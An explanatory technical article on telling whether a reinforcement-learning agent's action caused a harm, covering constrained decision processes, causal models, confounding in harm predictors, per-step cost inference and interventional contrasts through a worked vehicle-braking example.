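# Telling whether an agent's action caused a harm or only accompanied it: interventional and counterfactual contrasts in reinforcement-learning safety

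## Actions, harms and three kinds of causal question

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and receiving a numerical score for the results. Researchers use it to steer vehicles, control robots and propose medical treatments, and the agent's actions are sometimes followed by harm. Attributing a harm to an action means working out whether the action contributed to the harm or the two merely tend to occur together, as ambulance sirens and broken legs do even though the sirens don't break legs.

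The agent's records show what it did and what happened next, but not what would have happened if it had acted differently. Any claim that the action contributed to a harm depends on that missing information. For this problem, safe reinforcement learning provides ways to count harms and keep them below a limit, while causal inference provides ways to state, and sometimes measure, what an action changes.

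### Rewards, costs and the constrained decision process

At each step the agent's environment is in some state, such as a vehicle's speed, position and sensor readings. The agent picks an action and receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. This set-up is called a Markov decision process. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards multiplied by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay.

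Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman introduced in 1999, as the field's prevalent formalism. Beside the reward r(s, a) stands a cost c(s, a), for example 1 on entering an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, together with a limit d. The agent's problem is then:

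maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

A common way to solve it is to replace the limit with a penalty and train the agent on r − λc. The training procedure raises the multiplier λ while the policy's expected cost exceeds d and lowers it when the expected cost is below d.

The limit applies to an average. Suppose each collision counts as 1, nothing is discounted, and the limit is 0.01 per drive. A policy that crashes once in a hundred drives then satisfies the constraint. A limit on the average is weaker than requiring safety at every step, as *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) points out. It also differs from requiring that a whole run stay safe with some stated probability.

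A more basic problem for attribution is that the cost marks that something unsafe happened, whether or not the agent's action caused it. If every collision has a cost of 1, a vehicle hit from behind at a red light incurs the same cost as one that ran the light and crashed.

Learning algorithms partly overcome this by estimating a cost action-value. *SGPC* (2026), a method for learning from experience that another policy may have generated, defines it as the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An action several steps before a crash can therefore carry some of the predicted cost. But an action's contribution is the difference between the forecast for that action and the forecast for a comparison action, and the cost action-value gives only one forecast. The comparison could be doing nothing or following a trusted safe policy.

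In the offline version of the problem, which *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses, the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded runs. The logging policy, an earlier rule followed by a human or machine, chose the actions in those runs. If that policy responded to danger, its actions will be correlated with harm in the records, whether or not they caused any.

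### A vehicle that brakes

The arithmetic from here on uses one small example with invented numbers. A vehicle makes many drives, and at one moment in each drive it either brakes (A = 1) or does not (A = 0). The harm event, the defined bad outcome at or after the time of the action, is a collision (Y = 1). On some drives there is an obstacle ahead (U = 1).

| | Share of drives | How often the logging policy brakes | Collision probability without braking | Collision probability with braking |
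|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead (U = 1) | 20% | 90% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| No obstacle (U = 0) | 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.05 |

When there is an obstacle ahead, braking halves the risk of a collision. On a clear road, braking raises the risk slightly, for example because a car behind may run into the vehicle. An obstacle makes the logging policy more likely to brake and makes a collision more likely, so it is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the harm.

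### Equations that survive an intervention

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and a noise term. For the braking vehicle there are three:

U = f_U(N_U)

A = f_A(U, N_A)

Y = f_Y(U, A, N_Y)

The middle equation is the logging policy. U is the obstacle and the Ns are the noise terms, though many texts reserve U for noise. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use the same form for a job-training programme, with a person's education and motivation in place of the obstacle.

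Each noise term stands for all the factors outside the model that, together with a variable's direct causes, determine its value. N_Y might cover a wet road, worn tyres and the attention of the driver behind. Once all three noise terms have values, the equations determine the obstacle status, the action and the outcome. Drives differ because their noise terms differ, and a complete SCM includes a probability distribution over those terms. Modellers often also assume that the noise terms are independent, which may be false on a real road. If fog were left out of the model but made the logging policy slower to brake and collisions more likely, N_A and N_Y would vary together and fog would be a second confounder.

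The do-operation makes this a causal model rather than an ordinary statistical one. To impose braking, written do(A = 1), we replace the equation for A with A = 1 and leave the other two equations unchanged. The obstacle still affects whether the vehicle collides, but no longer affects whether the vehicle brakes.

This works only if the remaining equations stay the same, an assumption that Wang and colleagues call autonomy. That assumption can fail. If the vehicle began to brake on every drive, local drivers might learn to keep their distance, and the f_Y that fitted the old records would no longer hold.

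Potential outcomes are a second notation for the same idea. Jerzy Neyman introduced them for experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended them to observational data in 1974. For any one drive, Y(1) is the outcome if the vehicle brakes and Y(0) is the outcome if it does not. In the SCM, Y(1) = f_Y(U, 1, N_Y) and Y(0) = f_Y(U, 0, N_Y), with the same obstacle status U and noise N_Y in both. A condition called consistency links these to the data by requiring that the recorded outcome is Y(1) on a drive where the vehicle braked. Consistency needs a specific definition of "braking", because Y(1) has no single value if a light touch and an emergency stop both count as A = 1.

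Each drive happens only once, so nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same drive. Holland (1986) called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

The decision process of the previous pages can easily be written as an SCM. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) use three equations, for the action, the reward and the next state, each with the current state and a hidden common cause among its inputs. Standard reinforcement learning leaves the action for the agent to choose. An SCM has an equation for how actions were chosen before the agent arrived, as Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) emphasise in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*. Introducing a new policy is then a do-operation that replaces the old rule with the new one. Bareinboim and colleagues also warn that a table of transition probabilities describes either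 what follows an action in the records or what follows when someone imposes that action, and that the two can differ when there is a hidden common cause.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about causes into three kinds, which he pictured as the rungs of a ladder.

The lowest rung concerns association. For example, did collisions happen more often in the recorded drives when the vehicle braked than when it did not? The association between braking and collision is the difference between two conditional probabilities, P(Y = 1 | A = 1) and P(Y = 1 | A = 0), which can be calculated from the recorded drives by counting alone.

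Second-rung questions are about the effects of acting. If the vehicle braked on every drive, whatever lay ahead, how much more or less often would it collide than if it never braked? The answer is the interventional contrast, P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)), with not braking as the comparison action. The contrast can also apply to a narrower group, such as drives with an obstacle. An experimenter could in principle estimate it by flipping a coin on each drive to decide whether the vehicle brakes.

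The top rung concerns a single case that has already happened. For a drive in which the vehicle braked and then collided, the question is whether it would have collided had it not braked. The counterfactual contrast compares the recorded outcome with the outcome of the same drive, with the same obstacle status and noise, under the comparison action. Because the unseen outcome is uncertain, the answer is usually a probability. For this question, it is P(Y(0) = 0 | A = 1, Y = 1), called the probability of necessity. Bareinboim and colleagues also illustrate the ladder with hard braking, but their top-rung question is whether braking prevented an accident in a case where none occurred.

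One model can give very different answers on the three rungs. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, construct a population in which doctors give a drug mainly to patients with a certain symptom, which appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if everyone were given the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one were. The drug therefore appears beneficial in the records, although giving it to everyone is harmful on average. Of the patients who went untreated and died, about 2% would have lived with the drug. The first comparison can be made from records and the second from a clinical trial, but no trial can sample the third quantity directly, because patients who have died untreated cannot then be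 given the drug.

Questions on the upper two rungs, interventional and counterfactual, can have different answers even when the records are unbiased. Suppose someone offers a player $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and the player says heads and loses. Wang and colleagues, who take the case from an earlier textbook, note that the interventional effect of saying heads rather than tails is zero, because it averages over flips and either guess wins half the time. The counterfactual question holds the actual flip fixed. That flip came up tails, so saying tails would have won the player $10,000.

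### Before the action and after the harm

An agent deciding whether to brake and an investigator looking at a wreck both want to know what braking does, but they have different information. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, distinguish four questions about an individual. They illustrate these with Juanita, a 55-year-old, and Lipitor, a drug that some patients blamed for their diabetes.

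- Forecasting: Juanita has started on the drug. Is she likely to develop diabetes?
- Backcasting: she has diabetes. Did she take the drug?
- Decision: she is wondering whether to take it. What should she do?
- Attribution: she took it for three years and developed diabetes. Was that because of the drug?

Forecasting and backcasting are statistical exercises and involve no causal claim. Backcasting is easily mistaken for causal inference because statisticians have long described it as finding the "probabilities of causes". Dawid and Musio object to the phrase because, even if we could infer from Juanita's diabetes that she had taken the drug, the drug might not have caused it. Likewise, a diagnostic tool can identify the action that most probably preceded a crash without showing that the action caused it.

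Decision and attribution are both causal questions, on the second and third rungs respectively. A decision compares two forecasts, one for each action, and Dawid and Musio argue that it needs no counterfactuals. This remains true when the decision concerns one person or one drive. *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) points out that a question about a single subject is still prospective if the treatment has not happened yet, because there is no fact for the alternative to contradict. So scoring an action in one state, before the agent takes it, is a second-rung problem.

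In a question of attribution, both events are known and only the relation between them is uncertain. Juanita took the drug and has diabetes, but the drug may not have caused it. Courts have to deal with such questions. In 2014 more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, the maker of Lipitor, and had to show first that the drug can cause diabetes and then that it had done so in the individual cases. The court found the first point unproven for doses of 40 mg and below, left it open for 80 mg, and held that the plaintiffs could not establish the second point in the two test cases. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) quotes John Stuart Mill's remark from 1843 that it is generally much easier to find the effects of a given cause than the cause of a given effect.

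The investigator knows the outcome, which the agent did not. A collision after braking is evidence about the noise term. Perhaps the road was wet, or the car behind was too close. The collision is also evidence about whether there was an obstacle, if nobody recorded that. An action can therefore be correctly scored as the better option beforehand and correctly identified as the cause of a harm afterwards. For example, a vehicle that brakes for an obstacle lowers the probability of a collision from 0.8 to 0.4, but if a lorry then runs into the back of it, braking may still have caused that collision.

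## Why a harm predictor can blame the wrong action

A harm predictor is a model trained on recorded runs to estimate the probability of harm, given the agent's observations and actions. If it is trained on the braking vehicle's records, it may treat braking as dangerous even though braking prevents collisions on average. The error comes from the logging policy's rule for when to brake, so recording more drives under the same policy would not remove it.

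### Braking in the records

In 10,000 recorded drives, the probabilities in the braking example give these counts on average:

| | Drives | Collisions | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, vehicle braked | 1,800 | 720 | 40% |
| Obstacle, vehicle did not brake | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Clear road, vehicle braked | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Clear road, vehicle did not brake | 7,200 | 144 | 2% |

The vehicle collided on 760 of the 2,600 drives when it braked (29.2%) and on 304 of the 7,400 drives when it did not (4.1%). Braking is therefore associated with a collision rate about 25 percentage points higher. Both rates are correct as forecasts, so someone who knows only that the vehicle braked on a recorded drive should put the chance of a collision at 29.2%.

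Imposing an action gives different figures, because it does not change how often there is an obstacle. That share stays at 20% whether the vehicle always brakes or never does:

P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.120

P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.176

The interventional contrast is −0.056. Braking on every drive would lead to 56 fewer collisions per thousand drives than never braking.

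The sign changes because the logging policy braked mostly when there was an obstacle. Obstacles were present on 69% of the drives with braking but only 3% of those without it, so the association comes from comparing mostly obstructed roads with almost entirely clear ones.

An agent that learned to avoid braking because of this association would collide more often. The logging policy collides on 10.6% of drives overall, while a vehicle that never brakes collides on 17.6%.

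### Adjusting for the obstacle

The remedy is to compare like with like. The contrast is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 when there is an obstacle and 0.05 − 0.02 = +0.03 on a clear road. Weighting each contrast by its group's share of all drives gives 0.2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 × 0.03 = −0.056, which is the interventional contrast again. Statisticians call this adjustment, and its general form here is:

P(Y = 1 | do(A = a)) = Σᵤ P(Y = 1 | A = a, U = u) P(U = u)

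The ordinary conditional probability P(Y = 1 | A = a) is the same sum, but weighted by P(U = u | A = a). Because these weights depend on the action, the result depends on how the logging policy chose actions.

Adjustment works here because, once we know whether there is an obstacle, braking depends only on the noise term N_A, which is independent of the collision noise N_Y. The 200 obstacle drives without braking are therefore comparable to the 1,800 with braking. If there were a second confounder, such as fog, we would have to adjust for it too.

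The records must also contain both actions in each group. If the logging policy had braked for every obstacle, the 0.8 could not be estimated from them. The adjustment should also leave out anything that the action changes. Braking causes some rear-end collisions by closing the gap to the car behind, so adjusting for the gap measured after braking would hide part of the harm that braking does.

Even a correct estimate of braking's average effect is a poor guide to when to brake. A vehicle that brakes only for obstacles collides on 9.6% of drives, a lower rate than if it always braked. To find that policy, an agent needs to compare braking with not braking separately for drives with an obstacle and drives without one.

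### When conditional and interventional probabilities agree

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, prove that the two kinds of probability coincide when the available information X includes every direct cause of the action:

P(Y | X = x, A = a) = P(Y | X = x, do(A = a))

A hidden cause of the action, such as the random number a policy draws when it explores, does not bias a harm predictor if it affects nothing else. In practice, the agent must observe the relevant state, and nothing unobserved may influence both the action and the harm. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) makes the same point about forward models, which predict the state an action will lead to. Under these conditions, a model trained on logged interactions does not need special causal methods if the data cover the relevant actions and states.

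In online reinforcement learning, the agent learns from actions it takes itself during training. Schulte and Poupart argue that in this setting there is no hidden common cause of action and outcome. The policy that gathers the data and the policy in training receive the same observations, and anything that influences an action does so through those observations, so the learner has that information too. The argument also covers an agent that reuses stored experience from earlier versions of its policy, since every version had the same observations.

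Bareinboim has raised a possible exception, a gambler whose choices depend on how drunk he is. If he does not recognise this, his own experience is confounded. Schulte and Poupart reply that a program's interface defines its possible inputs, so a learner with access to the program is unlikely to miss a cause of its choices.

That seems right for a learner that keeps all of the policy's inputs, but a separate harm predictor may not have them. Suppose the vehicle's policy uses radar and the predictor receives only camera images. An obstacle that only the radar detects is a hidden common cause for the predictor, even though the predictor learns entirely from the vehicle's own drives.

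A learner that relies on someone else's records faces this problem more often. Schulte and Poupart illustrate it with a player who shoots only when he is healthy and close to the goal, and who scores only if the goalkeeper is unfit. The player is healthy half the time, and the goalkeeper is independently fit half the time. A coach who can see where the player is, but not whether he is healthy, finds that half of all shots from close range go in. If the coach ordered the player to shoot from close range regardless of his health, only a quarter would go in, because half the time the player would be unwell and miss. The player knows his own health, so his experience would give him the same answer as an experiment.

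Their driving example, adapted from earlier work, is closer to the braking vehicle. A human driver brakes on seeing the tail light of the car in front, but the drone filming the traffic does not capture tail lights. An agent that learns from the footage therefore lacks one of the driver's reasons for braking. If the braking vehicle's records left out the obstacle in the same way, a learner would have only the 29.2% and 4.1% figures and could not adjust them for the obstacle. Not all offline data have this defect. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was first trained on records of expert games, in which both players could see the whole board.

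Online learning has a further weakness, which *Bad Habits* (2023) calls policy confounding. An agent's own policy can create a correlation that the agent then uses as a shortcut. Suppose a trained vehicle always moves into the left lane when it sees an obstacle. Lane position then predicts obstacles, and a harm predictor may learn to rely on the lane and ignore the obstacle. Its forecasts will be wrong when something else puts the vehicle in the left lane. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes such shortcuts as habits that work only on the trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that the agent usually follows. This is compatible with Schulte and Poupart's theorem, which concerns probabilities given all the relevant observations, because a predictor that ignores the obstacle no longer estimates those probabilities.

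The theorem also does not extend to attribution after the fact. Schulte and Poupart show that even an online learner needs a causal model to work out what another action would have led to, given the observed outcome.

### One label for a whole run

So far the harm predictor has judged a single action. In practice a run may contain hundreds of actions, and often the only label is that a supervisor stopped or rejected the run. Constrained learning algorithms work better with a cost at every step, so researchers have developed methods that divide the label among the steps.

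Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, start from a fixed set of recorded runs. A supervisor halts each unsafe run at its first unsafe step, and that run receives the label C = 1. Safe runs receive C = 0. A recurrent neural network, which processes a run one step at a time, learns to predict the label by minimising the squared error. If Ĉₜ is its prediction from the states and actions up to step t, the cost of that step is:

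c̃ₜ = Ĉₜ − Ĉₜ₋₁

If the prediction rises from 0.2 to 0.6 at a step, for example, that step gets a cost of 0.4. A correction at the last step makes the costs add up to C. An existing offline algorithm then trains a policy to keep the total within a limit.

Gelo and colleagues prove that this redistribution leaves every policy's expected total cost unchanged, so the same policies satisfy the limit and the same one is best. But the proof requires only that each run's costs add up to its label. It would still hold if the whole cost were assigned to a random step, so it gives no reason to trust the individual scores. The proof also ignores discounting, which makes a cost count for more when it is moved to an earlier step.

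The experiments used a simulated highway, where coming within a set distance of another vehicle counted as unsafe, and a simulated robot arm that had to avoid a spherical region. For each, Gelo and colleagues generated 5,000 runs, mainly with policies that pursued reward and ignored safety. They compared their method with training on the single final label and with a classifier that scored steps as hazardous. They report that violation rates fell by a factor of about five with no statistically significant loss of reward, although a test on so few training runs could miss a moderate loss. The method was also more robust than the alternatives when the researchers shifted the stopping points by up to 15 steps or flipped a fifth of the labels.

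*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) deals with an agent that can still act and request new labels, but knows neither the cost of each step nor the limit on the total cost. Each label marks whether a run has broken the constraint by a certain point. If a run is acceptable at step 20 and unacceptable at step 40, the violation happened between those steps.

Their estimator is also a recurrent network, but it multiplies the values it gives to steps, whereas Gelo and colleagues add them. Each step gets a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors up to step t is the estimated probability that no violation has yet occurred. Training fits these products to the labels with cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no outcomes. The cost of a step is the negative natural logarithm of its factor. A step that cuts the estimated probability from 0.9 to 0.45 has a factor of 0.5 and a cost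 of 0.69, while a step that leaves it unchanged has a cost of 0. As the policy improves, the estimator trains again on newly labelled runs.

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated control tasks with a hidden cost limit of 25. Its average cost was below 25 on all of them, whereas a simpler estimator with the same limited information exceeded the limit on seven. Safety sometimes reduced the reward. On HalfCheetah, a task with a running two-legged figure, TraCeS earned a reward of about 2,370, compared with 3,010 for an algorithm that was given the true cost.

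In a small trial with a human labeller, the HalfCheetah figure stayed upright for 150 steps in 67% of test runs, compared with 50% for an earlier feedback method and 33% for the simpler estimator. Each percentage is based on only 30 runs.

### Whether the scores identify causes

These results show that per-step scores can help train safer policies, but not that a high-scoring step caused the harm. We can check this with the braking vehicle. Suppose Gelo and colleagues' predictor is perfectly accurate and the vehicle makes its only decision at the first step. Before that step, the predicted probability of a collision is the overall rate, 0.106. The step's score is the new prediction minus 0.106.

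| Information in the records | Cost of braking | Cost of not braking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | +0.186 | −0.065 | +0.251 |
| Action, with an obstacle ahead | +0.294 | +0.694 | −0.400 |
| Action, on a clear road | −0.056 | −0.086 | +0.030 |

If the records leave out the obstacle, the difference in predicted harm between braking and not braking is the misleading association, so not braking scores better. If the records include the obstacle, the difference is the correct contrast both with and without an obstacle. A policy learner that compares actions in the same state would then brake for obstacles.

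Even then, braking for an obstacle gets a harm score of +0.294, although it halves the risk. The predictor takes the state and the action together, so the step's score combines the effect of discovering the obstacle with the effect of responding to it. Someone who searched a recorded run for steps with high harm scores would find the braking step and could easily take a sensible response for a mistake. Attribution requires comparing two actions, but the score only compares the forecasts before and after a step.

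An action with no effect can receive a high score in the same way. Suppose the action is switching on hazard lights instead of braking, and the lights never affect collisions. Collisions happen on 40% of drives with an obstacle and 2% of drives without one. The logging policy switches the lights on in 90% of drives with an obstacle and 10% of drives without one, so collisions happen on 28% of drives with the lights on and 3% of drives with them off. The overall collision rate would be 9.6% whether the lights were always on or always off. But if the records omit the obstacle, switching on the lights still receives a score of +0.187.

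TraCeS partly protects against this. Low and colleagues explain that a step receives little credit if similar steps are also common in accepted runs, so routine steering corrections would not score highly just because they happen before crashes. Credit goes to steps "disproportionately associated with rejected trajectories". But the hazard lights fit that description, since they are on in 77% of the drives that end in a collision and 21% of the others.

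More frequent labels help show when a violation occurred. If the lights come on at step 10, the collision happens at step 30 and a label at step 20 shows no violation, that label is evidence that the cost belongs after step 20. When Low and colleagues provided labels every 100 steps instead of every 20, the average cost on one walking task rose from 22.6 to 28.0, above the limit. They suggest that less frequent labels make it harder to separate behaviour that merely accompanies violations from behaviour that is diagnostic of them.

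But frequent labels show when a violation happened, which may be long after its cause. If the vehicle fails to brake at step 10 and collides at step 30, a label at step 20 moves the blame away from the mistake.

Low and colleagues checked their scores against the simulators' true costs. The scores were low where the true cost was zero and peaked near the step where the total cost crossed the limit. This is good evidence about when runs became unacceptable, but the true cost marks unsafe steps, not the actions that led to them. Low and colleagues claim only that the scores are surrogates useful for control, not that they recover the hidden costs.

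Gelo and colleagues are less consistent. In their results section, they claim that the method recovers "meaningful temporal causality", but in their limitations section they say that it captures "statistical, not causal, associations" and identifies risky situations rather than hazardous actions. The braking figures support the more cautious statement.

Neither set of experiments was a hard test of the causal reading. One of the highway datasets came from a policy that chose its actions at random, which rules out confounding of those actions, and the other policies apparently saw the same traffic as the learner. A stronger test would be to hide a common cause from the predictor, or reverse the correlation between a harmless action and the harm, and then check whether the scores changed. Unlike a method restricted to a fixed set of records, TraCeS might correct a wrong attribution during training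 because it gets new labels. If its policy stopped using the hazard lights, the collisions would continue and the new labels would reflect that.

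## Interventional contrasts and how they are estimated

The per-step costs of Gelo and colleagues compare the forecast of harm before a step with the forecast after it. An interventional contrast compares two forecasts from the same state, one for the action and one for the comparison action. For a state s, an action a and a comparison action a₀, it is:

Δ(s) = P(harm within H steps | s, do(a), then π) − P(harm within H steps | s, do(a₀), then π)

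The horizon H is the number of steps within which a harm counts. The continuation policy π chooses every action after the first. The two forecasts differ only in the first action, and a negative contrast means the action makes harm less likely than the comparison action would. The contrast between braking and not braking is −0.4 with an obstacle ahead, +0.03 on a clear road, and −0.056 averaged over all drives.

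### The contrast as a difference in cost

Suppose that the first harm in a run costs 1 and ends the run, that nothing else costs anything, and that later costs count as much as earlier ones. The total cost over H steps is then 1 if a harm occurs and 0 if it does not, so its expected value is the probability of harm. The contrast is therefore a difference between two cost action-values:

Δ(s) = Q_C(s, a) − Q_C(s, a₀)

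*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) treats cost the same way. In its setting, an agent can fail only once per episode, so the expected cost is also the probability of failure. If an episode could contain several collisions, the difference in expected cost would instead be a change in the expected number of collisions.

With discounting, a value no longer equals the probability of an event. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu et al., 2026) shows this for the probability of reaching a goal safely. A success at step T adds only γᵀ to the value, so a likely but distant success can have a small value. The same is true of harm, and discounting can therefore change which of two actions looks more harmful. Suppose one action leads to a crash at step 10 with probability 0.3, and another leads to a crash at step 100 with probability 0.5. With γ = 0.99,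 their cost values are 0.27 and 0.18, so the action less likely to cause a crash looks worse.

Many algorithms already compute the cost advantage, which is closely related to the contrast. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as A_C(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s), where V_C(s) is the expected cost when the policy chooses the action. A positive advantage means the action has a higher expected cost than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. In *Direct Advantage Estimation*, Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021) interpret an advantage as a causal effect relative to what would normally happen. They restrict this interpretation to fully observed environments without confounders.

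The logging policy brakes for 90% of obstacles, so its expected cost with an obstacle ahead is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44. Braking has an advantage of −0.04 and not braking has +0.36. Subtracting the second from the first gives the contrast of −0.4, but the advantage of braking alone is close to zero because the policy nearly always brakes. *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, instead measures an action's excess risk over a safe reference policy.

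The advantage also explains why braking for an obstacle received a harm score of +0.294 from a perfect predictor. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way of splitting a run's total between the agent and chance, which it treats as the moves of an imaginary second player. For a drive in which the vehicle met an obstacle, braked and collided, the forecast changes as follows:

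| Event | Change in the forecast | Probability of collision afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Drive begins | | 0.106 |
| Obstacle appears | +0.334 | 0.44 |
| Vehicle brakes | −0.04 | 0.40 |
| Collision happens | +0.60 | 1 |

The score of +0.294 is the sum of the changes for the obstacle and for braking. Separating them gives braking the correct sign. Braking could still have played a part in this collision despite the +0.60 for chance, because the −0.04 is an average over all drives with an obstacle.

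### The later policy and the horizon

The contrast between two actions depends on what the agent does afterwards. Suppose the probability of a collision is 0.4 if the vehicle brakes for an obstacle and 0.8 if it doesn't, so failing to brake raises the risk by 0.4. If the policy makes an emergency stop a second later, the 0.8 falls to 0.45, and failing to brake raises the risk by only 0.05. An early error is therefore harder to detect when the policy is good at correcting mistakes. Both figures are correct, but the increase of 0.05 assumes that the emergency stop works, and the risk rises by the full 0.4 if it fails. A poor policy can also make a sound action look dangerous, for example if the vehicle brakes and then speeds up again before passing the obstacle.

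A contrast means little unless its author states the continuation policy. The policy keeps changing during training, so the contrast for the same action in the same state may also change.

An action's advantage depends on the policy's later behavior only as long as that action still affects expected future reward. In an example from Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, an agent earns 1 for moving up and 0 for moving down, and then reaches the same next state either way. The action-value of each move includes everything the policy will earn later, but the difference between them is always 1. They prove that if the expected value at some later time is the same whatever the first action was, nothing after that time affects the advantage. In a simplified version of the video game Breakout, they found that advantages changed less than action-values from one policy update to the next. But they expect advantages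 to be unstable too when actions lead to entirely separate branches.

The horizon can also change the contrast's sign. Suppose the obstacle is three seconds away and, on 5% of drives with an obstacle, a car behind hits the braking vehicle within a second. Braking then has a contrast of +0.05 over a one-second horizon and the full −0.4 over five seconds.

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, faced this problem with a simulated four-legged robot, which may scuff a foot and fall only several steps later. They label each state by whether the run continues for the next H steps without a terminal event, such as a fall, and train a network to predict the label. The loss gives less weight to later failures because their link to the current state is less certain. In their tests, longer horizons handled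 delayed failures better but were harder to learn and could make the predictor too cautious when conditions changed.

A very long horizon also makes the contrast smaller. The logging policy collides on 10.6% of drives. If the horizon covers the current drive and the next 20, the probability of at least one collision is above 0.9 whichever action the vehicle takes now, and the contrast for braking at an obstacle shrinks from −0.4 to about −0.04. A suitable horizon is long enough for the action to have its effect and short enough to exclude most unrelated harms.

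### Rolling out a forward model

One way to estimate the contrast is to simulate both actions with a learned forward model:

1. Start the model in state s and impose the action a.
2. Draw a next state from the model's prediction.
3. Let the continuation policy choose an action there, draw another state, and continue for H steps.
4. Record whether a harm occurred.
5. Repeat n times, and take the share of rollouts (simulated runs) with a harm.
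6. Do the same with a₀ as the first action, and subtract the second share from the first.

*CRRL* (2026), a system that helps an autonomous vehicle recover from failures, uses a simpler version. It gets the collision probability of each candidate action by querying a causal Bayesian network, which is a graph of variables with a probability table for each. If a query fails, for example because the network has no data for that situation, the system skips that candidate. If every query fails, it takes the first candidate on the list. This is a poor default in unfamiliar situations, where every query is most likely to fail.

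The estimate has a sampling error, because the rollouts are random. If p₁ and p₀ are the two harm probabilities and all the rollouts are independent, the standard error is:

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / n]

For braking on a random drive, p₁ = 0.120 and p₀ = 0.176, so the contrast is −0.056. With 100 rollouts per action, the standard error is 0.050, nearly as large as the contrast. A 95% interval would typically run from about −0.15 to +0.04, and roughly one estimate in eight would have the wrong sign. With 1,000 rollouts per action, the standard error is 0.016 and the interval runs from about −0.09 to −0.03, which is enough to determine the sign.

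A larger contrast takes fewer rollouts to detect. If every rollout starts with an obstacle ahead, the contrast is −0.4 and the standard error with 100 rollouts per action is 0.063, so 100 are more than enough. Rare harms require many more. If an action doubles the probability of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the contrast reaches twice its standard error at about 120,000 rollouts per action.

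Extra rollouts cannot correct errors in the model. Suppose the model overestimates the collision probability by 0.03 with braking and underestimates it by 0.03 without braking. The estimated contrast then settles at +0.004 however many rollouts we run. If the model overestimated both probabilities by 0.03, the errors would cancel. Errors also tend to accumulate over longer horizons, because each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction.

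A model trained on records that leave out the obstacle has the same problem, because more rollouts would only give a more precise estimate of the misleading association.

### Sharing noise between paired rollouts

We can reduce the sampling error by pairing each rollout in which the agent brakes with one in which it doesn't. Both rollouts use the same obstacle status and the same random draws for events such as the reaction of the driver behind. Simulation researchers call this the method of common random numbers.

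Pairing leaves the expected contrast unchanged. Taken alone, each rollout still draws its noise from the same distribution as before, so each action has the same average harm, and the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. Only the spread changes. *FlowCred* (2026), which compares prompts for a video generator, gives the variance for n pairs:

Var = (σ₁² + σ₀² − 2σ₁₀) / n

Here σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of the two outcomes and σ₁₀ is their covariance, which is positive if the same noise tends to be bad for both. With independent noise, the covariance is zero. For instance, if only some draws produce an obstacle, sharing the obstacle status between the two actions ensures that both face obstacles equally often.

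How much this helps in the braking example depends on the noise the rollouts share. In the third row of the table below, the model draws one number between 0 and 1 for each pair of rollouts, and a vehicle collides if that number is below the collision probability for its action.

| Noise shared within each pair | Contrast | Standard error, 100 pairs | Standard error, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
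| None | −0.056 | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| Obstacle status | −0.056 | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| Obstacle status and collision noise | −0.056 | 0.032 | 0.010 |

Sharing all the noise improves precision about as much as running two and a half times as many rollouts. Even so, 100 pairs are not quite enough to determine the sign of the contrast.

Sharing more noise does not always reduce the standard error. If the conditions that made braking dangerous were the ones that made not braking safe, sharing the collision noise as well as the obstacle status could raise the standard error for 100 pairs from 0.040 to 0.046, while the contrast stayed at −0.056. *DC-Ada* (2026), a method for adapting the sensors of robot teams, relies on the covariance being positive when two candidates differ only slightly and their runs stay similar. Sharing noise may help little when two actions quickly lead to very different situations.

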